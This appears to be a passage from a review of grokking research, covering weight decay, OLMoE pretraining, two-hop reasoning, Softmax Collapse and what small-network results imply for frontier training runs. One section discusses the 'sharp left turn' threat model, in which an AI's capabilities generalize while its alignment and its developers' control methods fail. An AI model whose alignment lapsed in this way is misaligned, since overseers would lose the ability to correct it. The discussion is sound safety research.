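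The language models behaved like the one-pass image networks. Even without weight decay, the gap between training and test loss was close to zero, so there was no overfitting to correct. Weight decay nevertheless lowered the final training loss. D'Angelo and colleagues explain this by its effect on the learning rate. Adam's steps turn a short weight vector more than a long one, so the effective learning rate is proportional to

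η / ‖w‖

Weight decay keeps the weight norm ‖w‖ small and the effective learning rate high. One experiment tested this by training a model without weight decay (λ = 0) and adjusting its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with weight decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, this reproduced the whole loss curve of the run with weight decay, for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3.

The benefit of weight decay comes late in training. A high effective learning rate makes the updates noisier, so the loss is higher for much of the run. Once the learning rate has fallen, the noise fades and the model with weight decay overtakes the one without. The same pattern had appeared in work on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, where AdamW overtook Adam only after about 80% of training. This looks a little like grokking because weight decay helps only after a long wait, but the improvement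 is in the training loss.

Weight decay also prevented numerical instability. With a learning rate of 0.001 and texts of 1,024 tokens, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training and did not recover. The runs with weight decay stayed stable, as did a 32-bit run without it. A lower learning rate also prevented divergence but slowed training.

In 2026, Liu, Cao and colleagues suggested a further benefit of weight decay, that AdamW's limit of about 1/λ on each weight would keep logit margins below the threshold for Softmax Collapse. But at λ = 0.1 this limit is 10, and a logit sums hundreds of products of weights and features, so it can far exceed the 32-bit threshold of 16.6 without any weight reaching its limit. Weight decay may well reduce the margins in practice, but the limit on individual weights does not guarantee that they stay below the threshold.

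D'Angelo and colleagues used only small language models and trained them on text that hardly repeats. Their image results suggest that weight decay would regain its effect on generalization if a language model saw the same text many times. But even in the image experiments, the weight norm alone did not determine test error, because networks with the same final norm had different test errors depending on the learning rate earlier in training.

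### A search in the pretraining of OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They studied mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry separately, using ten saved versions of the model evenly spaced over its training, which was close to a single pass through the data.

They had to redefine both memorization and generalization. A training text counts as memorized from the first saved version of the model at which its loss is, and remains, below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each saved version to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions. A question counts as learned once the model answers it correctly and makes at most one error on it afterwards.

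Li and colleagues grouped the texts by when the model memorized them and the questions by when it learned them, then matched text groups to question groups with similar content. In the four matched pairs they show for mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this "local grokking" because different parts of the data go through it at different times. The model also had to memorize many more texts before its benchmark scores began to rise in mathematics and code than in common sense and chemistry.

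This local version of grokking does not meet the original definition. Li and colleagues write that grokking of most data at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". The local version also uses a much weaker standard of memorization. They chose the loss threshold ε separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the texts counted as memorized before the end of training, and in their robustness tests ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At these losses, the typical probability of the correct token is only 14–22%. A text can reach such a loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model has never seen it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in single-pass training.

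The jumps in accuracy come partly from how the questions were sorted. A group of questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a certain step will show a jump at that step, even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. OLMoE was also still training on new text during the delay. The later improvement may come from that text, whereas in modular arithmetic the network improves on held-out equations without any new training data.

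The internal measurements are more informative. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues listed the experts each text used most in every layer. They measured the distance between two texts as the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text's list into the other's. Within a domain, this distance rose while the model was memorizing the texts and fell after their loss had levelled off. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last one. The distance between mathematics and code texts did not decline steadily, so the change within domains is not just a general shift in how the router works.

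The model's internal processing of a text can therefore keep changing after the loss on that text has stabilized. It is less clear whether this change causes better generalization. The correlation between the distance and benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, but Li and colleagues used only checkpoints saved after accuracy had begun its lasting rise. With fewer than ten points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

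Muckatira and colleagues used a different substitute for the split into training and test data. They trained LLaMA-style models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on C4, a collection of web text, and tested them on five grammatical phenomena from the BLiMP benchmark. They divided the test items by how much the training text had exposed the model to them. The models became accurate first on the more exposed "training" items and later on the less exposed "validation" items.

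That is delayed generalization in language-model pretraining, but the split is much weaker than in modular arithmetic. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the models may already have trained on other sentences that follow the relevant grammatical rule. We would also expect a model that improves gradually to master familiar items before unfamiliar ones, so a lag alone is not strong evidence of a separate memorizing stage.

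### Two-hop reasoning far past memorization

The clearest case of grokking with language-like data comes from training on a small set of artificial facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born.

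Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer from scratch with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of λ = 0.1. Their main data set had 2,000 invented entities with 20 relations each, or 40,000 single facts. The network trained on all of these facts and on some of the two-step inferences that follow from them, and then had to complete other inferences.

Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new inferences had not exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on new inferences became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. This meets the original definition of grokking, since the training set was fixed, training accuracy was nearly perfect and the test set was separate. The delay also fits the time scale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), which is 100,000 steps with these settings. The network generalized after about seven times that many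 steps.

The optimizer settings are close to those of ordinary language-model training, but the data was repeated far more often. The training set contained about 314,000 facts and inferences. At 512 per step, the network had seen each one about 23 times when it had memorized them and about 1,100 times when it generalized. Grokking in this experiment required an unusually small and often repeated data set, but not unusual optimizer settings.

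#### The ratio of inferences to facts

The delay depended strongly on φ, the number of training inferences divided by the number of single facts available for making them. In the run above, φ was 7.2. At φ = 18, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so there was almost no delay. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but held φ at 9, the delay stayed about the same, measured in passes over the data.

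They conclude that the distribution of the data, not its size, determines whether a network groks. This can be reconciled with the idea of a critical data size because, in this set-up, φ is another form of the training fraction. Each fact can combine with about 19 others, so the network trains on 38% of the possible inferences at φ = 7.2 and 95% at φ = 18. Adding entities enlarges both the training set and the task, so the fraction stays the same.

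Comparing circuit efficiency leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are A single facts and, for each one, an average of φ facts that can be inferred in two steps. A network that memorizes everything must store about (1 + φ)A items. A network that reasons in two steps needs to store at most 2A, because it keeps one copy of the single facts in its lower layers for the first step and another in its upper layers for the second. At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes about four times as much storage as reasoning, regardless of the number of entities.

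Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the single facts, which appeared in training only on their own and never as part of an inference. The network never learned to combine these facts with each other, even after 2 million steps. The need for a second copy also explains this failure, because nothing in training rewarded copying these facts into the upper layers.

#### What the follow-ups add

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used a transformer that applies the same weights in several successive layers, so it does not need a second copy of each fact. This network did learn to combine facts it had seen only separately. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but could not reliably answer questions that combined those facts until after a million, which again meets the original definition of grokking.

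He and colleagues then added training inferences that paired each of these facts with an ordinary one, once as the first step and once as the second. The network still saw no combinations of two set-aside facts in training, but it now learned to solve them within 300,000 steps. Like the network that had grokked, it first worked out the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) and then the answer. It did equally well when the researchers later taught it new facts. With enough varied examples, a network can therefore acquire the same reasoning without a long delay.

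In another run, they added inferences that used the set-aside facts only as the second step. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the network did not recover the intermediate entity while computing its answers, so an accuracy curve alone cannot show which method a network has learned.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the idea to questions based on Wikipedia. Real text states few of the inferences that follow from each fact, so the study raises φ by adding synthetic ones, some of them factually wrong. It concludes that grokking "is not an artifact confined to contrived toy datasets", but its method makes the real data more like the artificial data. Wang and colleagues found that a high φ shortens the delay, so better reasoning after such a change is not by itself evidence of grokking. Researchers still use invented facts because they are simple to generate and control.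 *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), for example, trains GPT-2-like models on data built the same way as Wang and colleagues'.

### Softmax Collapse in a language model

A language model can fit a few tokens perfectly while its average loss stays high. In the 110-million-weight model of Liu, Cao and colleagues, about 4,000 of the roughly 131,000 tokens in each training step (about 3%) had undergone Softmax Collapse and had a loss of exactly zero.

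Many of these tokens come from stock phrases in web pages. The tokens that collapsed most often include "example" and "org", from the address "example.org", and "last", from forms that ask for a first and a last name. The model has evidently learned these phrases thoroughly. This differs from the memorizing stage of grokking because the phrases are common, so the model will usually predict them correctly in new text too. The other 97% of tokens still produce ordinary gradients, which makes a slingshot unlikely.

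In image classifiers, Softmax Collapse makes the logits grow abnormally fast, and a more precise loss calculation slows this growth. In the language model, the logits instead grew larger with the more precise calculation. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss.

Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute this to uneven word frequencies. The image data had the same number of examples of each class, but in text a few tokens are extremely common. Training pulls the features towards the output weights of these tokens, and the weights towards the features, so the average weight vector and the average feature vector grow in the same direction. Softmax Collapse pushes the two averages in opposite directions. On this account, the rounding error had been counteracting a larger source of growth, which the 64-bit loss left unopposed. Subtracting the average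 weight vector from the output layer stabilized the logits, which supports the explanation.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can reduce precision. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so two logits near 498 that differ by less than 2 may become equal when stored in that format.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to frontier runs, because the model was small and trained without weight decay (λ = 0), whereas large language models typically use about 0.1. Researchers also disagree about how logits drift. Earlier work reported that they can fall towards negative infinity, but Liu, Cao and colleagues could not reproduce this in models with 19 million and 150 million weights, even with the software on which the original experiments were based. They suspect that an undocumented detail of the implementation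 or the hardware explains the difference.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" also warns that Softmax Collapse may become more common as laboratories adopt 8-bit and 4-bit formats. That depends on which calculations use these formats. If the loss is still computed in 32 bits, the threshold for collapse stays at a logit margin of 16.6, even if the rest of the arithmetic is less precise.

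### Where frontier training repeats its data

Language-model training resembles the grokking experiments more closely when it repeats data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is relevant because high-quality human text is running out. Developers who cannot find more text might train for longer on what they have, hoping that the model moves from memorizing to a general solution. This argument relies on an analogy with small networks. Wang and colleagues' network needed about 1,100 passes over its data, far more than a run that repeats its best text five or ten times. A larger model may need fewer passes to memorize, but that would only make memorization happen sooner, not the later shift to a general solution.

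Fine-tuning on a small data set is closer to the grokking experiments, because a large model can fit the data within a few passes. Song and Ye's results suggest that this favours grokking, since their larger networks grokked because they memorized much faster than they generalized. But a pretrained model, unlike a randomly initialized one, already has useful features, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, networks whose starting features suited the task generalized without delay.

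Fine-tuning is also usually too short for weight decay to have much effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to follow programming instructions with three passes over about 20,000 examples, in batches of four, which took about 15,000 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00005, the time scale 1/(ηλ) would be 200,000 steps even with λ = 0.1. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Weight decay on these matrices pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, not towards smaller weights overall.

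Experiments by He and colleagues show that a delay can still return in fine-tuning. They taught their grokked network 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and the inferences that followed from the old ones. The network could immediately use a new fact as the first step of an inference, but not as the second. To use new facts reliably in the second step, it needed either another grokking phase or many more examples of inferences that used them. The network was small and its world was artificial, but developers also fine-tune models on new facts without listing everything that follows from them.

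Generalization after memorization is not always grokking. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a language model memorizes facts, then learns to use them in a second round of fine-tuning. The model generalizes because its training data changes, whereas in grokking a model generalizes through more training on the same examples.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems resembles the original experiments more than pretraining does. The model attempts the same problems repeatedly, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers can hold back similar problems as a test set, which gives a clear split that pretraining lacks. A model could also earn its rewards by memorizing the final answers. If it solves every training problem on every attempt, all attempts at a problem earn the same reward. Methods that learn by comparing those attempts then lose their learning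 signal, much as a network does once it has memorized its training equations.

Two differences make the outcome hard to predict. First, the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem, so the text it learns from keeps changing even when the problems stay the same. Second, weight decay acts slowly if the learning rate is very low. With a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁶ and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the time scale 1/(ηλ) would be ten million steps. A late improvement on the held-out problems would then need another explanation, such as the continued variety of the model's attempts.

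## Whether an effect that depends on tuning is evidence about frontier runs

Some writers on AI safety treat grokking as a small-scale case of the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system becomes capable in many new domains but its alignment (its pursuit of what its developers intend) fails to carry over. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects that some AI will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the methods that had seemed to keep it under control will then stop working.

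Soares argues mainly from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, which gave humans appetites for food and sex. Humans later became clever enough to invent contraception, which satisfies one of these appetites without producing descendants. Their abilities reached far beyond the environment in which they evolved, but they never adopted leaving many descendants as their own goal. Soares expects the same of AI because many different training tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers.

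None of this depends on grokking, which is relevant only to whether capabilities improve suddenly. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists a sudden jump as an optional part of the threat model. The main claims are that capabilities generalize to many domains, that earlier alignment techniques fail during this change, and that people cannot intervene successfully. A sudden jump would make successful intervention less likely, because people might not notice in time.

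A grokking experiment differs from a sharp left turn in two large ways. First, a network that learns modular division has no alignment to lose. Second, its test equations come from the same table as its training equations, whereas Soares is concerned with domains far from the training data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on two-step reasoning, the network grokked but never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own. A sudden gain on familiar kinds of questions therefore need not extend to unfamiliar ones.

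The claim about alignment is disputed. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI.

### The sceptical argument

The case against using grokking as evidence about frontier runs has three premises:

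1. Grokking occurs only under unusual settings.
2. Developers tune frontier runs away from those settings.
3. An effect that occurs only under settings a run avoids is weak evidence about that run.

Quintin Pope was at first excited by grokking as a minimal example of how neural networks generalize. In a 2023 review of grokking papers, subtitled "grokking is maybe not that big a deal?", he argued that it results from moderately bad training set-ups, in which a network starts by memorizing and weak regularization slowly corrects the mistake. Developers would presumably train a very capable AI with a good set-up, so he saw little reason to expect the results to transfer. He thought networks don't normally grok on MNIST because researchers have tuned their settings extensively for that task, which they had not done for modular arithmetic.

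Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call grokking an "edge case", a surprising effect that rarely appears in practical applications. They note that it mostly occurs on small algorithmic data sets, and that researchers greatly enlarged the starting weights to produce it on other kinds of data. They also cite Pope's concern that such simple domains "will lead to biased results that don't generalize to more realistic setups".

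Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that fit one odd phenomenon and predict nothing else, but they don't conclude that researchers should ignore grokking. Edge cases can test general theories of deep learning, and work on grokking led Prieto and colleagues to find a numerical fault in softmax and develop a more stable replacement.

Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered a network that had grokked, calls grokking "a fragile and transitionary state you get when your hyper-parameters are just right" in a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). With modulus 113, for example, the one-layer transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) grokked at training fractions of 30% to 50%. At 60% or more it generalized immediately, and at 20% or less it had not generalized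 after 40,000 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking with modulus 401. The network generalized immediately when trained on 20% or 30% of the equations and never generalized with 5% or 10%. They attribute the immediate generalization to the larger number of training equations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because even 5% of the larger table is about 8,000 equations, twice as many as in the run with modulus 113 that grokked.

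Wang and colleagues' network grokked with fairly ordinary optimizer settings, so the premise about unusual settings needs correcting. Only the network's small, heavily repeated data set was unusual. Developers come closer to using such data in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so the sceptical argument is stronger for pretraining than for later stages of a frontier run.

### Sudden learning without a delay

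Better tuning can remove the delay and still leave a sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three further tasks, using new random examples at every step: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and picking out the one special symbol in a list. The networks almost never saw the same addition problem twice, so they had no fixed training set to memorize. Training and test loss fell together, but still dropped sharply at certain points.

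When Nanda and colleagues limited the training data to 700 examples for addition and 512 for each of the other tasks, the networks grokked. Limited data therefore caused the delay, but not the sharp drops.

The addition task also shows how an average can hide sudden learning. Each answer had six symbols, and the network learned them at different times, with a sharp drop in the loss for each. Most of these drops appeared as small bumps in the average loss, but one, around step 270, was not visible because it overlapped with another. A language model's average loss covers far more than six skills, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that each skill improved smoothly.

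Broad abilities could still improve gradually. Nanda thinks something like "true reasoning" is plausibly a mix of many circuits, each with its own transition, and the ability would improve gradually if those transitions happened at different times. A narrow skill that depends on one circuit is more likely to improve suddenly. Nanda says much more evidence from real models is needed, and the three tasks here are tiny.

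### Gradual change before a sudden jump

It is tempting to conclude that the circuit behind a sudden improvement also forms suddenly. Nanda and colleagues found otherwise in their main network, which learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the equations. They first worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number by waves of a few frequencies, much like Gromov's solution, and its logit for an answer c is approximately

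Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. This network used five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits.

Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two progress measures that track the learning of the rule separately from memorization. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they remove everything from the logits except the waves that implement the rule, and it falls as the rule improves. The excluded loss is the training loss when they remove only those waves, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the rule for its training answers.

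| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The rule took shape gradually in this network's weights, over about 8,000 epochs, while the test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped suddenly, and only when weight decay removed the memorized solution, which had been interfering with the rule's answers.

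A test of the network's internals could have detected the rule thousands of epochs before the network's answers improved, which is encouraging for safety evaluations. However, Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies by examining the network after training, and networks trained from different seeds used different frequencies. They suggest checking all 56 possible frequencies instead, but this still requires knowing in advance that the network will use waves. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. Finding the measures took a lot of manual work, even for a small network that solves one task.

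Plots can also exaggerate how sudden the jump is. In the original division run, the rise in test accuracy took up about 90% of the steps. Pope points out that it looks abrupt because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Grokking with weight decay is often much faster, but anyone who calls the rise sudden should still report how many steps it took.

### Rare skills in a well-tuned run

The assumption that developers tune frontier runs away from grokking is weaker for rare skills than for common ones, because developers tune for overall performance. A skill that affects one token in a million contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so settings that are excellent on average could leave that skill in the range where grokking occurs, and nothing in the tuning process would reveal it.

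Grokking also requires the network to memorize its few examples, which usually takes repetition, but in pretraining a model may see a rare text only once. There must also be enough examples for training to eventually favour the rule. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with modulus 113, the network failed to generalize when trained on 20% of the equations and generalized immediately when trained on 60%, so it grokked only within a range of training fractions spanning less than a factor of three.

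Even a narrow range could include some of a frontier model's skills, because the model learns a great many of them from very different amounts of data. The most likely candidates are skills whose few examples recur often, for instance because many websites copy the same text. The pretraining studies by Li and colleagues and by Muckatira and colleagues do not show how common this is, because they did not control how often the model saw each example. A direct test would add an invented rule to ordinary pretraining text, vary the number of examples and how often each recurs, and measure accuracy on new examples throughout the run.

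### What sensitivity to settings reveals about causes

Grokking's sensitivity to settings also helps researchers find out why it happens. If the delay roughly doubles when weight decay is halved, weight decay is probably part of the cause, much as a response that grows with the dose suggests that a drug works. Researchers would have fewer such tests for an effect that appeared at every setting.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a network trained without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss, one of their progress measures, did not rise. This suggests that the rule never formed during the run, and that weight decay does more than clean up after a rule that would have formed anyway. Networks also grokked with moderate dropout instead of weight decay, but not with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

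A known mechanism supports conclusions about a frontier run only if its conditions hold there. Circuit efficiency, for example, requires a memorized solution that a general one can replace. A language model doesn't memorize most of its pretraining text, so the theory gives no reason to expect delayed generalization on the data as a whole. Grokking's sensitivity to settings makes it more informative about frontier runs, but some of that evidence supports the sceptics.

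Numerical results transfer even less well. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with a weight decay of λ = 1 at modulus 113. At modulus 53, it never generalized with λ = 1 but grokked with λ = 5. Since the right weight decay can differ this much between two versions of modular addition, researchers can't assume that a threshold found in one of them will hold for a language model.

### Possibility, mechanism and frequency

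Whether sensitivity to settings weakens the evidence depends on what researchers want to infer from it. One well-documented run is enough to show that sudden generalization is possible, even if it occurs only at carefully chosen settings. The original division run therefore refutes the claim that a network which has memorized its training data and fails on new examples will always keep failing. It doesn't show that a frontier model can suddenly generalize to an unfamiliar domain.

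An effect that depends on tuning can still be evidence about how sudden generalization happens if it changes with the settings as the proposed mechanism predicts. The inverse relationship between delay and weight decay matches the prediction over a wide range, and Xu and colleagues proved a version of it for ridge regression. But networks can also grok while their weight norm grows, so shrinking weights can't explain every case. Predicting sudden generalization in a frontier run therefore requires identifying the mechanism and showing that the run meets its conditions.

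Grokking experiments provide almost no evidence about how often sudden gains occur in frontier runs. Researchers usually chose the settings because they produce the effect, as Power and colleagues did for the division run and Liu and colleagues did for MNIST, so the share of published runs that grok reflects those choices. Estimating the frequency in frontier runs requires data from large training runs, tested often enough to distinguish a jump from steady progress.

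### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the probability that the next frontier run contains a sudden gain, in which a skill goes from near chance to near perfect between two routine tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before anyone has observed grokking, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that neural networks can generalize suddenly at all. The evaluator gives the frontier run a 40% chance of a sudden gain if they can and zero if they can't. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

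Then researchers publish the first grokking run. The evaluator now knows that networks can generalize suddenly, so the probability rises to 40%. This assumes that, if sudden generalization is possible, researchers are equally likely to find a small example whether or not the frontier run will have a sudden gain.

Next, another group picks a new toy task and adjusts the settings until a network groks. The group would be about equally likely to succeed in either case, so the probability stays at 40%, even after ten more such results.

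Finally, a third group matches a small experiment to the frontier run as closely as possible and fixes the settings in advance. The evaluator thinks that a sudden gain would appear in this experiment with a probability of 60% if the frontier run will have one, and 20% if it won't. If a sudden gain does appear, Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 67%

If no sudden gain appears, the result is

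(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

| Evidence | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| First grokking run | 20% | 40% |
| Another run with settings chosen to produce grokking | 40% | 40% |
| Sudden gain in a matched experiment | 40% | 67% |
| No sudden gain in a matched experiment | 40% | 25% |

If grokking disappears when the settings resemble those of a frontier run, the probability should fall, although here it stays above the original 20%. An evaluator who was already certain that networks can generalize suddenly would have started at 40%, and the first run would not have changed that estimate.

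The result depends heavily on the 60% and 20%, which represent how informative a small network is about a large one. If a sceptic chose 45% and 40% instead, a sudden gain in the matched experiment would raise the probability only from 40% to 43%. People could agree on every grokking result and still disagree about frontier runs, because experiments on small networks alone cannot establish these two numbers.

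### Reporting an alignment experiment built on grokking

Grokking involves only a gain in capability, so an experiment on the sharp left turn needs a second behaviour that could fail. For example, researchers could train a small network to add pairs of numbers but output a "refuse" symbol for certain pairs. They could then test whether it still refuses on new pairs of that kind after its addition suddenly improves.

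The report on such an experiment should give success rates over a range of settings and many seeds, including failed runs. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers state their hypotheses in advance, publish negative results, and check whether the choice of metric or the initialization scale explains the effect. For grokking, that means reporting loss as well as accuracy, because accuracy can jump while the loss improves steadily.

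The experiment also needs a control network that learns the same task without a delay. Raising the training fraction from 30% to 60% in Nanda and colleagues' set-up removes the delay, and the network still learns to add with waves. If the refusals fail in both networks, the delay isn't the cause. If they fail only in the network that grokked, the cause may be the delay or the smaller training set. A second control could keep the data the same and remove the delay by scaling down the network's output, as Kumar and colleagues did.

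To bear on a particular frontier run, the experiment should match that run in ratios, because absolute settings mean different things in different networks. One such ratio compares the length of the run, T steps, with the time scale of weight decay:

T / (1/(ηλ)) = Tηλ

Nanda and colleagues' main run lasted 40,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 40 of these periods, and the network generalized after about 10. The 124-million-weight language model in the previous section trained for about 1.65 periods. For the small network to match that in 40,000 steps at the same learning rate, λ would have to be about 0.04. Given the inverse relationship between λ and the time to generalize, the network would then need about 250,000 steps, about six times the length of the run. An experimenter who matched the language model's number of periods would therefore probably see no grokking.

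The number of passes over the training data also matters. Nanda and colleagues' network made 40,000 passes, while the language model made at most one. An experiment that matches the weight decay but not the repetition still represents pretraining poorly. It might represent fine-tuning better if it uses the number of passes from an actual fine-tuning run.

Researchers who propose an early warning sign should also test it on networks that never generalize. Jeffares and van der Schaar show why with a deliberately absurd measure, the number of weights that round to a prime number. In a network that grokked, this number closely tracked test accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, because the weights start out too small to round to any prime and grow later in training. The same growth could happen in a network that only memorizes, and the measure would then give a false alarm.
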